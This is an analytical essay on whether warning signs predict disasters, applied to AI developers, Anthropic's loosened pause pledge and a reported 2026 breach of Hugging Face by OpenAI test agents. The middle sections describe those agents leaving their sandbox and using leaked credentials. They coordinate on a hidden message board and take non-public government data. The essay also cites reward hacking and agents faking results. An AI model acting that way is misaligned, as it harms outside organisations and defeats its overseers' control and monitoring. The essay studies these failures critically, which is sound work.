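Predictions get weaker when they go through several steps. Suppose safety climate has a correlation of 0.24 with injuries, ignoring the minus sign, and injuries have the same correlation with catastrophes. If climate were connected to catastrophes only through injuries, their correlation would be 0.24 times 0.24, or about 0.06. It could be higher if a bad climate also leads directly to neglected valves, but we can't infer that from the injury studies.

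Oil and chemical companies have tried to track the events that can lead to an explosion. In 2010, after the Texas City refinery explosion, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. The first two count leaks of dangerous material, with the most serious in the first. The third counts events in which a safety system had to act, such as a relief valve opening because the pressure got too high. The fourth tracks routine work meant to prevent these events, such as inspecting critical equipment on time.

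Leaks, overdue inspections and relief valve openings are more plausibly related to explosions than twisted ankles are. Leaks are also common enough to count, so a company with many plants can check whether those with overdue inspections go on to have more leaks than the others. That would be a proper test, because it would count plants whether or not they later had leaks. It is much harder to test whether plants with more small leaks have more explosions, because explosions are so rare. The counts also depend on honest reporting. A plant that records many relief valve openings may be more dangerous than its neighbor, or may just keep better records.

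Researchers can estimate how many accidents such a test would need. In the invented example, the backlog was present in 90 percent of the years with an accident and 60 percent of the others. It should therefore precede about 18 of 20 accidents, compared with 12 if it were unrelated to them. The probability of 18 or more by chance alone is below 1 in 250, so 20 accidents would be enough to detect a sign of this strength. If accidents happen once in 100 company-years, researchers need records from about 2,000 company-years, which 100 companies would provide in 20 years. If accidents happen once in 10,000 company-years, the same 100 companies would take 2,000 years to provide enough records.

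Nuclear power is in the second situation. Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published color-coded performance indicators for the country's power reactors, including how often each one shuts down unexpectedly. Roughly 100 reactors have since run for a quarter of a century, or about 2,500 reactor-years, without a meltdown. The first column of the table is empty, so no one can calculate how often a bad rating comes before a meltdown. The regulator can only compare its indicators with less serious events.

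In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The plant's performance indicators had been green, the best rating. A plant can therefore be rated green despite a serious danger, but this case is little evidence of how often that happens, since most other plants with green ratings presumably had sound lids.

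## Reading warning signs at AI developers

The leading AI developers are not much more than a decade old, so they have a much shorter record than the nuclear industry, and they publish far less about how they work. Writers who want to judge how safe these companies are have therefore turned to lists of warning signs from older industries.

### Four mechanisms from three disasters

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on organizational failure and look for them in the Challenger launch, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes. *Production pressure* gives people a reason to cut safety work short, until anyone who urges caution has to prove that going ahead is dangerous. *False assurance from prior success* means treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. *Erosion of independent oversight* happens when a regulator comes to trust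 an industry so much that it stops checking for itself. The fourth is Vaughan's *structural secrecy*.

Barkett and colleagues find all four warning signs at AI developers. A few companies are racing one another while the United States competes with China. Developers treat good test scores and the lack of catastrophe after earlier releases as evidence that a model is safe. Safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on a release. The companies also write and enforce most of the policies meant to restrain them, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing employees doing certification work for the FAA.

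Barkett and colleagues have uneven evidence for their claim that the burden of proof has shifted at AI developers as it did at NASA. Two of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 and 2016, before any of these companies had released a large language model. The evidence about NASA comes from witnesses who later testified about a teleconference on a particular night.

As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their companies had put products first. One of them, Jan Leike, was an executive at OpenAI and its head of alignment, so his resignation is better evidence that leaders heard a concern and disagreed than that the hierarchy hid it from them. "Erosion" is also an odd word for oversight that Barkett and colleagues call "embryonic." The FAA had held authority over Boeing for decades and could give it away,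 but AI developers have never had a regulator of that kind.

Barkett and colleagues also argue that AI developers are in a worse position because mechanisms that "appeared singly" in the old cases now appear together. But their account of Challenger includes both production pressure and false assurance, and elsewhere they say all four mechanisms enabled all three disasters.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of the comparison is the lack of conclusive evidence. Researchers' departures, revised safety policies and the gap between test results and safety in use all fit the normalization of deviance, but they also fit "organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions."

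The signs can still be useful evidence. A protest resignation, for example, is useful if safety researchers resign much more often from companies that are drifting than from companies that are learning. Nobody knows whether they do, because nobody has sorted companies into these two groups without using resignations as a criterion and then compared how often researchers resign from each.

### Hazards that people already knew about

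Kroll and colleagues hold that people knew about the hazards behind past disasters but did not act on them. If the same is true of AI, better detection will not help much, because no one has both the standing and the incentive to act. They recommend senior safety posts, rewards for "curmudgeons" who habitually find fault, and honest self-examination after near misses.

One of their AI examples fits this view poorly. A healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how sick they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but, according to Kroll and colleagues, failed to see how their choice of measure hid it, so this report would class the sign as unseen rather than overruled.

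Kroll and colleagues are also less critical of individuals than their summary suggests. They write that investigators should generally assume people acted in good faith on the information they had, which is close to Dekker's principle of local rationality. They criticize the incentives and structures around those people. A company could then "know" about a hazard in the sense that several employees do, while none of them has both all the relevant information and the power to stop work.

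They also reject the idea that AI is too new for traditional safety concepts to apply, and they dismiss talk of existential risk as a distraction from how systems fail in practice. Old lists can help with old problems, such as an alert that never reaches a manager, but they may help less with a hazard that earlier industries did not have, such as test subjects that cooperate to get around the test.

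### Anthropic's pause pledge

Most of the signs on these lists are hard to date, but one exception dates from February 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

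NASA waived its rule requiring a backup O-ring seal and kept flying. Anthropic similarly relaxed a rule that might have become hard to keep, and did so before that happened. The exemption refers to competitors, not to any discovery that the models are safer than Anthropic had thought.

Anthropic's reason was competition, and there is a serious argument behind it. If one developer stops while its rivals carry on, companies that may be less careful will produce the same technology at nearly the same time. On this view, Anthropic made the original pledge assuming that a pause by one company would reduce the danger, and then learned that it might not. A promise with honest conditions could also be better than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure. The new policy removed a restriction, but it also added safety roadmaps and risk reports.

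Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information or competitive events. The exemption counts against Anthropic by that standard, but it is one clause in one revision. The argument about rivals is also partly about safety, so safety reasons and competitive reasons are hard to separate here.

"Normalization" is also probably the wrong word for the change, because Anthropic changed a written rule openly instead of drifting away from it, and outsiders noticed within days. Critics of the change might do better to side with Kroll and colleagues and argue that the company understood the danger and chose to accept it.

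If a disaster involving Anthropic's models happens, investigators will probably put this revision near the top of their list of warning signs, but if none happens, historians may describe it as a sensible correction to an unrealistic promise. The policy's text will be the same either way, so a fair judgment of it is best written down now, before the outcome is known.

### What people knew before the Hugging Face breach

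Readers can compare such lists with a real breach from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

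On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

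The table lists the main events before July 11 and who knew about them by then. It draws on OpenAI's report, except for the Medicare entry, which comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI staff before July 11 | People outside OpenAI before July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents start leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages | No sign that anyone noticed | Did not know |
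| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, and an agent using the message board, at about that time | Did not know |
| May 26 | Agents on unrelated work use leaked credentials to write to Hugging Face | No sign that anyone noticed | No sign that anyone noticed |
| June 18 | An unreleased model gets non-public statistics from an Australian Medicare website | Did not know | Australian government did not know |
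| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the software store | Found out on July 5 | Did not know |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Did not know |
| July 4–5 | The software store fails | Responders found the takeover and shut the store down | Did not know |
| July 6 | OpenAI rebuilds the store and reports a flaw in its software | Knew | The software's maker, JFrog, learned of the flaw |
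| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | Knew | Did not know |
| July 8–10 | Agents reach the internet again, set up a new board and find leaked Hugging Face credentials | No sign that anyone noticed | No sign that anyone noticed |

The public apparently knew about none of this. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found the connection on July 20, after an alert about its own systems, and made its first public statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The message board became public on August 5, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

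The Medicare access took longer to emerge. OpenAI learned of it in August, while reviewing old records because of the Hugging Face breach. On September 10 it emailed the Australian government about the access at a publicly listed address, and the prime minister announced it later that month. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports he also agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

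Nearly everything in the table about May and June depends on OpenAI's own account. METR's researchers concentrated on July 7 to 13 and saw only one agent's transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the store. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of their work. After the breach, several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR does not record whether those researchers knew this in May or learned it later.

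### Which signs stand out now

Press coverage of the breach quickly focused on missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opens by saying that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them. OpenAI said more mildly that, "with the benefit of hindsight," some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Neither account separates what staff had seen from what investigators found later.

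OpenAI's report ends with a timeline that makes the breach look almost inevitable. It has 33 entries from before July 11, most of which describe agents gaining some new form of access. Investigators reconstructed nearly all of these entries from logs afterward. The timeline leaves out the internal team's observation in May and the alert of June 27, the two events a reader would most need to know about to judge the staff, though OpenAI describes both in the main text.

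The name Hugging Face also stands out much more now than it could have at the time. The site is one of the first places anybody would look for AI models and datasets, so its name must appear constantly in an AI company's records. On May 13 an agent used a leaked credential to look there for a missing file, and on May 26 other agents wrote to the site. These events now look like rehearsals for the July breach, but OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to it. If the agents had attacked some other company, investigators would presumably have searched the same logs for that company's name.

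In May, the agent used somebody else's leaked credentials, which was wrong whichever site it visited. Anyone who saw this could have objected without knowing what would happen in July, but OpenAI's report does not show that anyone saw it.

Staff noticed three ambiguous signs but did not conclude from them that outsiders were in danger. In late May, a team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI does not explain what the team thought of this or whom it told.

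The June 27 alert is closer to the record on shuttle foam. The tool had detected an agent scanning the internal network. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so the scanning may have looked ordinary. But the responders also found that agents were using a message board and moving through the network from the software store. The on-call staff considered this and let the test continue. OpenAI's report gives no reason for that decision.

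On July 5 the staff shut down the store, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker. The tests resumed two days later. Kroll and colleagues' phrase "not acted upon" therefore fits June rather well, but not July. OpenAI had treated the takeover mainly as a software flaw, much as NASA repaired its tiles or changed the material on the nose of the booster. The models were still inclined to look for a way out, and some of them had trained during the weeks when the message board existed.

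OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store. A reader who did not know about the breach could take them as proof that the repair worked, or as a sign that something was still trying to get out. OpenAI does not say whether anyone looked at them before restarting the tests.

If the new store had held, stopping for two days, fixing the flaw and reporting it might have looked like good practice, so the outcome alone is not a good reason to condemn the restart. But whatever the outcome, OpenAI can be criticized for resuming testing when the people in charge did not know what the responders had already learned. OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6, leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or of how much the agents' communication mattered. The responders to the June alert had identified that board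 more than a week earlier. This is a better example of structural secrecy at an AI developer than the public resignations, because the information did not reach the people who needed it even though there is no sign that anyone hid it.

False assurance may also have played a part. After the May observation, more than six weeks passed without any harm outside OpenAI that the company knew of, which would have reassured anyone who judged by results. Yet on June 18 one of its models had reached non-public government data, and nobody at OpenAI or in Canberra noticed. NASA's managers drew too much comfort from landings that really were safe, whereas OpenAI's record over those weeks only appeared to be.

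OpenAI's account contains no clear case of an overruled warning. It describes decisions but quotes no memo from before July 11 in which an employee describes the danger and asks to stop the tests. Such a memo may exist, and lawmakers or state attorneys general may find it. The record so far supports the claim that OpenAI's staff knew what some agents were doing, but not that they knew it would lead to an attack on another company.

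The general hazard was already known. The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*. OpenAI points to its own work on the problem from ten years earlier and says that every leading model does this to some extent. The company knew about cheating the way NASA knew about foam, as something that happened all the time and that engineers dealt with case by case. But someone who knew only that models cheat could not have predicted a break-in at Hugging Face that July.

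### Whether the record allows a count

An investigator needs to know how often similar signs led to nothing to judge how informative any of these signs was. There were certainly many similar signs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, and that Hugging Face is still the most severe case it has found.

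These numbers cannot be combined into a rate. METR's 44 incidents come from several companies and include misconduct that never affected an outsider. OpenAI's figure counts organizations, so one runaway test could account for many of them. The Business Times gives no dates for the incidents, and any that happened after July 13 could not have been warning signs of the breach. Neither source reports how many tests ran without incident.

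The result also depends on what counts as an accident. If only a breach as serious as the one at Hugging Face counts, most of the other incidents were lesser events, perhaps near misses, and unauthorized access was usually a poor predictor of disaster. If any entry into somebody else's system counts, the Medicare access was itself an accident, and OpenAI had it three weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

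Message boards show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The two reports describe at least one board from before the July rebuild and two set up afterward, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of the later two. Agents had used the earlier communication to help one another reach the internet, but it did not lead to an attack like the one in July. METR adds that other companies' agents have also made such boards. Nobody has published a full list, so the share that led to a serious breach is unknown.

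In METR's figures for this one incident, about 700 of the 1,200 agents that joined the message board, or 58 percent, went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in all. If the total was 20,000, the 700 would be 3.5 percent of it. The agents read the same messages and gave one another assignments, so their choices were not independent. For predicting the next breach, they are closer to one case than to 1,200, which makes joining the board a less reliable warning sign than the percentages suggest.

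OpenAI also selected nearly all the transcripts it gave the researchers by searching for traces of the message board or the intrusion. That was sensible for explaining the attack, but it is selection on the outcome, so an agent that faced an impossible task, explored a little and gave up would not be in the sample. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers reported that they did not catch some of these agents' errors for some time.

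OpenAI has better data on one possible sign, a task that the agent cannot solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This comparison is unusually informative because it includes the tasks that agents did not discuss.

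The finding is weak evidence of how often an unsolvable task leads to a breach. OpenAI admits that it is hard to make sure every task is solvable when training on such a large scale, so agents must often have met impossible tasks without attacking anybody. The finding is a good reason to remove broken tasks from a test, but treating every unsolvable task as a warning of a breach would have produced many false alarms.

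OpenAI's report lacks the comparison group needed to interpret one of its findings. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack and found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often as training went on. In hindsight the increase looks like an early warning sign, but OpenAI picked the run because of what the model later did, and the report includes no similar chart for models that never attacked anyone. If those models also probed more often as training went on, the increase would be a routine result of training and would not single out a dangerous model.

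OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company expanded the system after the attack, when it knew what kind of behavior to look for. In its report, OpenAI does not say how many alerts the system would have raised about tests that ended harmlessly. On June 27 a tool did raise an alert, and the staff who received it let the test continue.

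The search for earlier incidents is also far more thorough than any that OpenAI made before the breach. According to Information Age, the company is spending more than $500,000 a day to go through about 50 petabytes of records. The Straits Times reports that the review goes back to November 2025. It should produce a much longer list of warning signs. It could even give a fair count of how often the same behavior led to an incident, if OpenAI also recorded the ordinary tests in which the behavior appeared and nothing followed. But OpenAI has little reason to record those tests, because the review is meant to find victims.

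Other developers would have to do the same. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during testing. An outsider comparing the three companies would also need to know how hard each had searched for such break-ins.

One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, has already called the breach "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get." Most warning signs listed after disasters became famous only in hindsight, but this one is on record before any larger accident. Later readers will therefore be able to see how people interpreted it before they knew the outcome.

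## How warning signs at AI developers could be tested in advance

The remark that the Hugging Face breach might be the last warning shot has a date, but nobody will be able to score its accuracy, because its author did not say what would happen next, how likely it was or by when. The remark will look prophetic if a disaster comes in 2031, and if none comes, the author can reply that people heeded the warning.

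A useful forecast has to settle these points beforehand. Suppose a developer wants to know whether agents that reach the internet without permission are a sign of more serious problems later. Before the next round of tests, its staff could fill in an entry like this one and give a dated copy to an outside organization.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | An agent in a test reaches an internet address it has no permission to use |
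| Threshold | One such contact in a round of testing, whatever the agent does there |
| Outcome | One of the company's agents gets into another organization's system without permission |
| Time window | 60 days from the contact, or from a random date in a round without one |
| Forecast | The probability of the outcome, which staff write down on the day the window opens |

Because the threshold is written in advance, investigators can't count failed attempts to reach the internet as warnings just because a breach followed, and the company can't dismiss a brief contact as too trivial to count just because the year was quiet.

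Staff also have to record every contact that leads to nothing and what they did about it. Whoever decides whether a break-in happened should not know which rounds had a contact. If a definition turns out to be bad, the company can replace it, but it should keep the old count and start the new one from zero.

The simplest check on the forecasts is calibration. As the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) defines it, people who say they are 80 percent sure should be right about 80 percent of the time. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be of no help in deciding which rounds to check. Suppose break-ins follow five of 100 rounds, and one forecaster says "5 percent" every time. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to check one round over another. A second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but much more useful, saying 20 percent for the 20 rounds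 with a contact, four of which lead to a break-in, and 1.25 percent for the other 80, one of which does.

The Brier score shows the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting a break-in as 1 and no break-in as 0, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.0475 and the second 0.0419. The scores are close because most rounds end without a break-in.

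Few organizations keep such records. *The world is more uncertain than you think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence, but most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data that would reveal such biases.

### Whether loosened policies follow rivals' releases

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that outsiders could run. Researchers would treat successive versions of AI developers' safety policies and model documentation as one body of text, code the direction of each change, and compare the changes with competitive events and safety incidents. If normalization is occurring, revisions should follow competitors' moves more than new safety information.

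Suppose, using invented rates, that if a company is normalizing deviance, 70 percent of its loosened commitments come within 30 days after a rival's major release, and if it is learning, 40 percent do. Over the next few years, coders find ten loosened commitments, seven of them within that window. Each of the seven favors normalization by 0.70/0.40, or 1.75 to one. Each of the other three favors learning by 0.60/0.30, or two to one. Together, the ten favor normalization by 1.75⁷ / 2³, or about six to one.

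An observer who started at even odds would now be 86 percent confident that the company was normalizing deviance, and one who started at 20 percent would be 61 percent confident. But a count of six out of ten revisions would have favored normalization by less than two to one, and a count of five would have favored learning by about two to one. So classifying one or two revisions differently could remove most of the evidence for normalization.

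The 40 percent can be estimated from how often rivals make major releases, because a company that ignores its rivals will still sometimes revise its policy just after one of them. If major releases come at random, every two months on average, about 40 percent of all dates fall within 30 days after one. The 70 percent is what coders would find if releases prompted half of the loosened commitments and the other half were unrelated.

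If rivals instead release a model every month, coincidence alone would produce 63 percent, and a company that reacts to its rivals half the time would reach 82 percent. A result of seven out of ten would then slightly favor learning. Monthly releases may be the more realistic assumption when several developers are competing, so coders need to decide which releases count as major before they look at the policies.

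The ten changes may not be independent either. One new policy document can loosen several commitments on the same date. If the ten changes came from three documents, two of which followed a release, the strength of the evidence would fall from 6:1 to about 1.5:1. Developers also watch each other, so one company's looser policy may prompt another's.

Coders would disagree about what counts as loosening a policy. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, it also added safety roadmaps and risk reports, and a coder who distrusts the company will weigh these differently from one who admires it. To reduce this bias, one group of coders could compare the old and new wording with names and dates removed, and another could date the releases without seeing the policies. Anyone who follows the field would still recognize the pause pledge. Companies also work on revisions for months,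 so a revision published just after a rival's release may not be a response to it.

Only revisions published after the coding rules should count as tests. Barkett and colleagues think researchers can test their predictions on the revision histories that are already public, but anyone writing rules today already knows about the famous revisions and could choose rules that give the expected answer. Those histories are still good for practice.

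A company that knows about the test could beat it by waiting 31 days, or by writing commitments so vague that it never has to loosen them. Even if the company didn't game the test, the result would show only whether it was normalizing deviance. To find out whether companies that do this later have more accidents, researchers would have to enter the result as an indicator with its own outcome and time window.

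### When a weak sign justifies action

A warning sign can be worth acting on even if an accident remains unlikely. Let *p* be the probability of an accident, *r* the share of that risk a response would remove, *L* the loss from an accident and *C* the cost of the response. The response is worth its cost if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*.

Suppose an accident would cost $2 billion, and a weak warning sign raises its estimated probability from 1 to 1.5 percent. The other figures here are also invented.

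| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected saving without the sign | Expected saving with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | $2.5 million | 10% | $2 million | $3 million |
| Halt to training | $200 million | 80% | $16 million | $24 million |

The inspection is worth its cost only because of the sign, but the sign is far from enough to justify the halt. Justifying the halt would require an accident probability above 12.5 percent or a loss above about $17 billion.

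An inspection can also produce better evidence. If it found a fault 20 times as common before accidents as at other times, the probability of an accident would rise from 1.5 to about 23 percent, and a halt would then be justified. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June 2026 that the ExploitGym test need not stop, they could still have taken a much less disruptive step, such as telling the leaders responsible for incident response about the agents' message board.

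People who want to stop training now are often worried about a loss much larger than $2 billion. If an accident could kill millions of people, a halt could be worthwhile even if the probability of an accident were 1 percent or far less, whether or not the warning sign had appeared. Their dispute with the developers is mostly about *L*, which can't be settled with a record of warning signs. It is also partly about *r*, because a halt by one company removes less of the risk if its rivals carry on, as Anthropic argued when it changed its policy.

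### Imagining a failure before it happens

People usually find indicators by studying the last accident. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, suggested a way to look for causes of failure in advance. Before a project begins, the leader tells the team to assume that the project has failed badly. The members write down reasons for the failure on their own, then take turns reading them out. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies do this exercise before releasing a model. For example, staff preparing a cyber test could imagine that their agents had broken into another company, then turn the best explanations into indicators to watch.

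The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. According to Klein, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for outcomes by 30 percent. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the study gave about 30 percent more reasons, but the researchers did not assess how good those reasons were. Premortems could therefore simply produce more false alarms.

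Collins also describes a better test, by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff in 2016. They gave 101 experienced program managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem, and others used ordinary brainstorming. The premortem teams identified more risks that a panel of experts rated both creative and plausible, and they were better at naming the rare, serious risks that the people on the real project had missed. This is encouraging because the study compared the teams' ideas with something that happened. But there were only about 20 teams, all working on one historical case.

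Other experiments measured people's confidence in a plan. In a 2010 study that Collins summarizes, a premortem lowered 178 students' confidence in a flu lockdown plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop among students judging a cybersecurity plan. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and neither study checked their confidence against outcomes.

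*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a larger set of studies, in which 2,345 people predicted basketball and football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced people's confidence, but also made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. People who did premortems were no more likely than others to act to improve their results. Participants worked alone on personal tasks, so teams may behave differently. Still, staff at an AI company could blame an imagined failure on hackers and reckless rivals and leave out their own decisions.

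EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper by contractors to the US Department of Energy, covers 39 premortems that identified 1,232 risks at the Savannah River nuclear site. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 came from premortems. The contractors took this as proof of success, but the premortems came before the other reviews and so had the first chance to name any obvious risk. The paper doesn't report how many of the risks materialized, which the site could have found out by going back to the registers.

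Premortems may also work best when nobody keeps a record. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) say they ran theirs on government strategies "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record," partly because a leak could damage support for the strategy. An AI company facing lawsuits would also worry about a record getting out. It could let staff speak freely in the meeting and afterward write down only the indicators and forecasts. But later investigators would then lack the reasoning behind them, which they would need to judge whether anyone had understood a danger.

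People who review the record later can also partly protect themselves against hindsight bias. Gordon's master's thesis, *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (2014), reviewed the research and found that the most reliable method is the one Kamin and Rachlinski mention, writing down other ways events could have gone. Slovic and Fischhoff had some success with this in 1977, but in one experiment it did not help professional judges. Paying people for accuracy or telling them to try harder has no effect. A short list of alternatives works better than a long one, which can make the bias worse. According to Gordon, when people struggle to think of more alternatives, the real outcome starts to look inevitable.

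A review form could therefore have reviewers list two or three other possible outcomes before they judge how clear a sign was. Gordon also suggests starting from how similar events have usually turned out, which requires records of those events.

### Case studies without the ending

*Accounting for hindsight bias* (Kerin, 2016) describes training videos that a British engineering institution's safety center made from real industrial accidents. The makers disguise each case and stop the video about three times so the audience can decide what to do next. They include the original budget pressure and some irrelevant information. The audience learns which accident it was only after the last decision.

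Kerin reports that participants often make the same choices as the people in the real event. That supports Dekker's principle of local rationality, at least for those decisions, and should make participants less sure that they would have done better. But Kerin gives no figures and says nobody had yet measured whether the videos improve learning.

Gordon describes a similar exercise on the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973. Colleagues who had served in Israeli military intelligence told her that trainee officers receive lightly disguised versions of the reports available before the war and must estimate the chance of an attack. They fail to predict it year after year. Gordon suggests that the war may not have been foreseeable from those reports.

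Both exercises would be more informative if they included cases in which nothing happened. Anyone taking a safety course can guess that the case ends badly, which makes caution look easier than it was. Without reports from quiet years, nobody can tell whether the Israeli trainees put the chance of war higher when war was coming. A trainee who always predicted peace would do well on the quiet years without learning anything about warning signs.

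An AI developer could use its own logs to check more fairly whether warning signs were obvious beforehand. Reviewers would read disguised accounts of several tests, a few of which led to a break-in. Each account would end on the day staff had to decide whether to continue, and reviewers would estimate the probability of a break-in. If their estimates were no higher for the tests that led to one, the company would have good reason to doubt that its staff had missed something obvious.

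### Where the data could come from

Most of the information this monitoring needs is inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving staff from the independent evaluator METR access like that of employees. According to the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, published by Clubic, the six METR evaluators have desks at the company and can use roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They cannot see some information, including customer data and the design of the models. Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. It can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

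Evaluators with this access could record the alerts and worries that led to nothing, and could see problems before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it tests AI models and wants this kind of work, but OpenAI's account of the breach supports the argument.

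OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

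Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

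These limits would affect a count of ambiguous signs most. An engineer who notices something odd is more likely to mention it in a chat message than in a formal report, and a company can keep such messages out of the count by defining the evaluators' task narrowly. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers will at least know where it could not look. Four months is also a short time to see whether a sign comes before an accident.

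Because METR works inside both companies, it could make their records comparable by applying the same definitions to both. Its Anthropic team does not share what it learns, even with METR colleagues on other projects, so the teams would have to agree on the definitions beforehand and compare only the published counts.

Evaluators may also have reasons to go easy on a company. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

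Developers' own risk reports are useful because they are dated. METR has already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. If a report gives probabilities, or at least names events that would prove it wrong, anyone can score it later as a forecast. A company can prevent such scoring by calling a risk "low" without defining the term, or by changing its categories from one report to the next.

Incident reports could supply the outcomes. Barkett and colleagues want a system like the one in US aviation, where staff can report problems anonymously and without blame. They also want companies to document safety objections formally and answer them in writing. The resulting register would contain dated warnings and the reasons for overruling them, which the records of Columbia and the Hugging Face breach lack. It would also include objections that turned out to be groundless.

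As with workplace injuries, fear of punishment could keep employees from reporting incidents. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Employees who believe the two men may report less, even if OpenAI is right.

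Evaluators could check for unreported incidents by searching a random sample of logs themselves. If they found 50 incidents and only 20 were in the company's reports, they could estimate that staff report about 40 percent of incidents.

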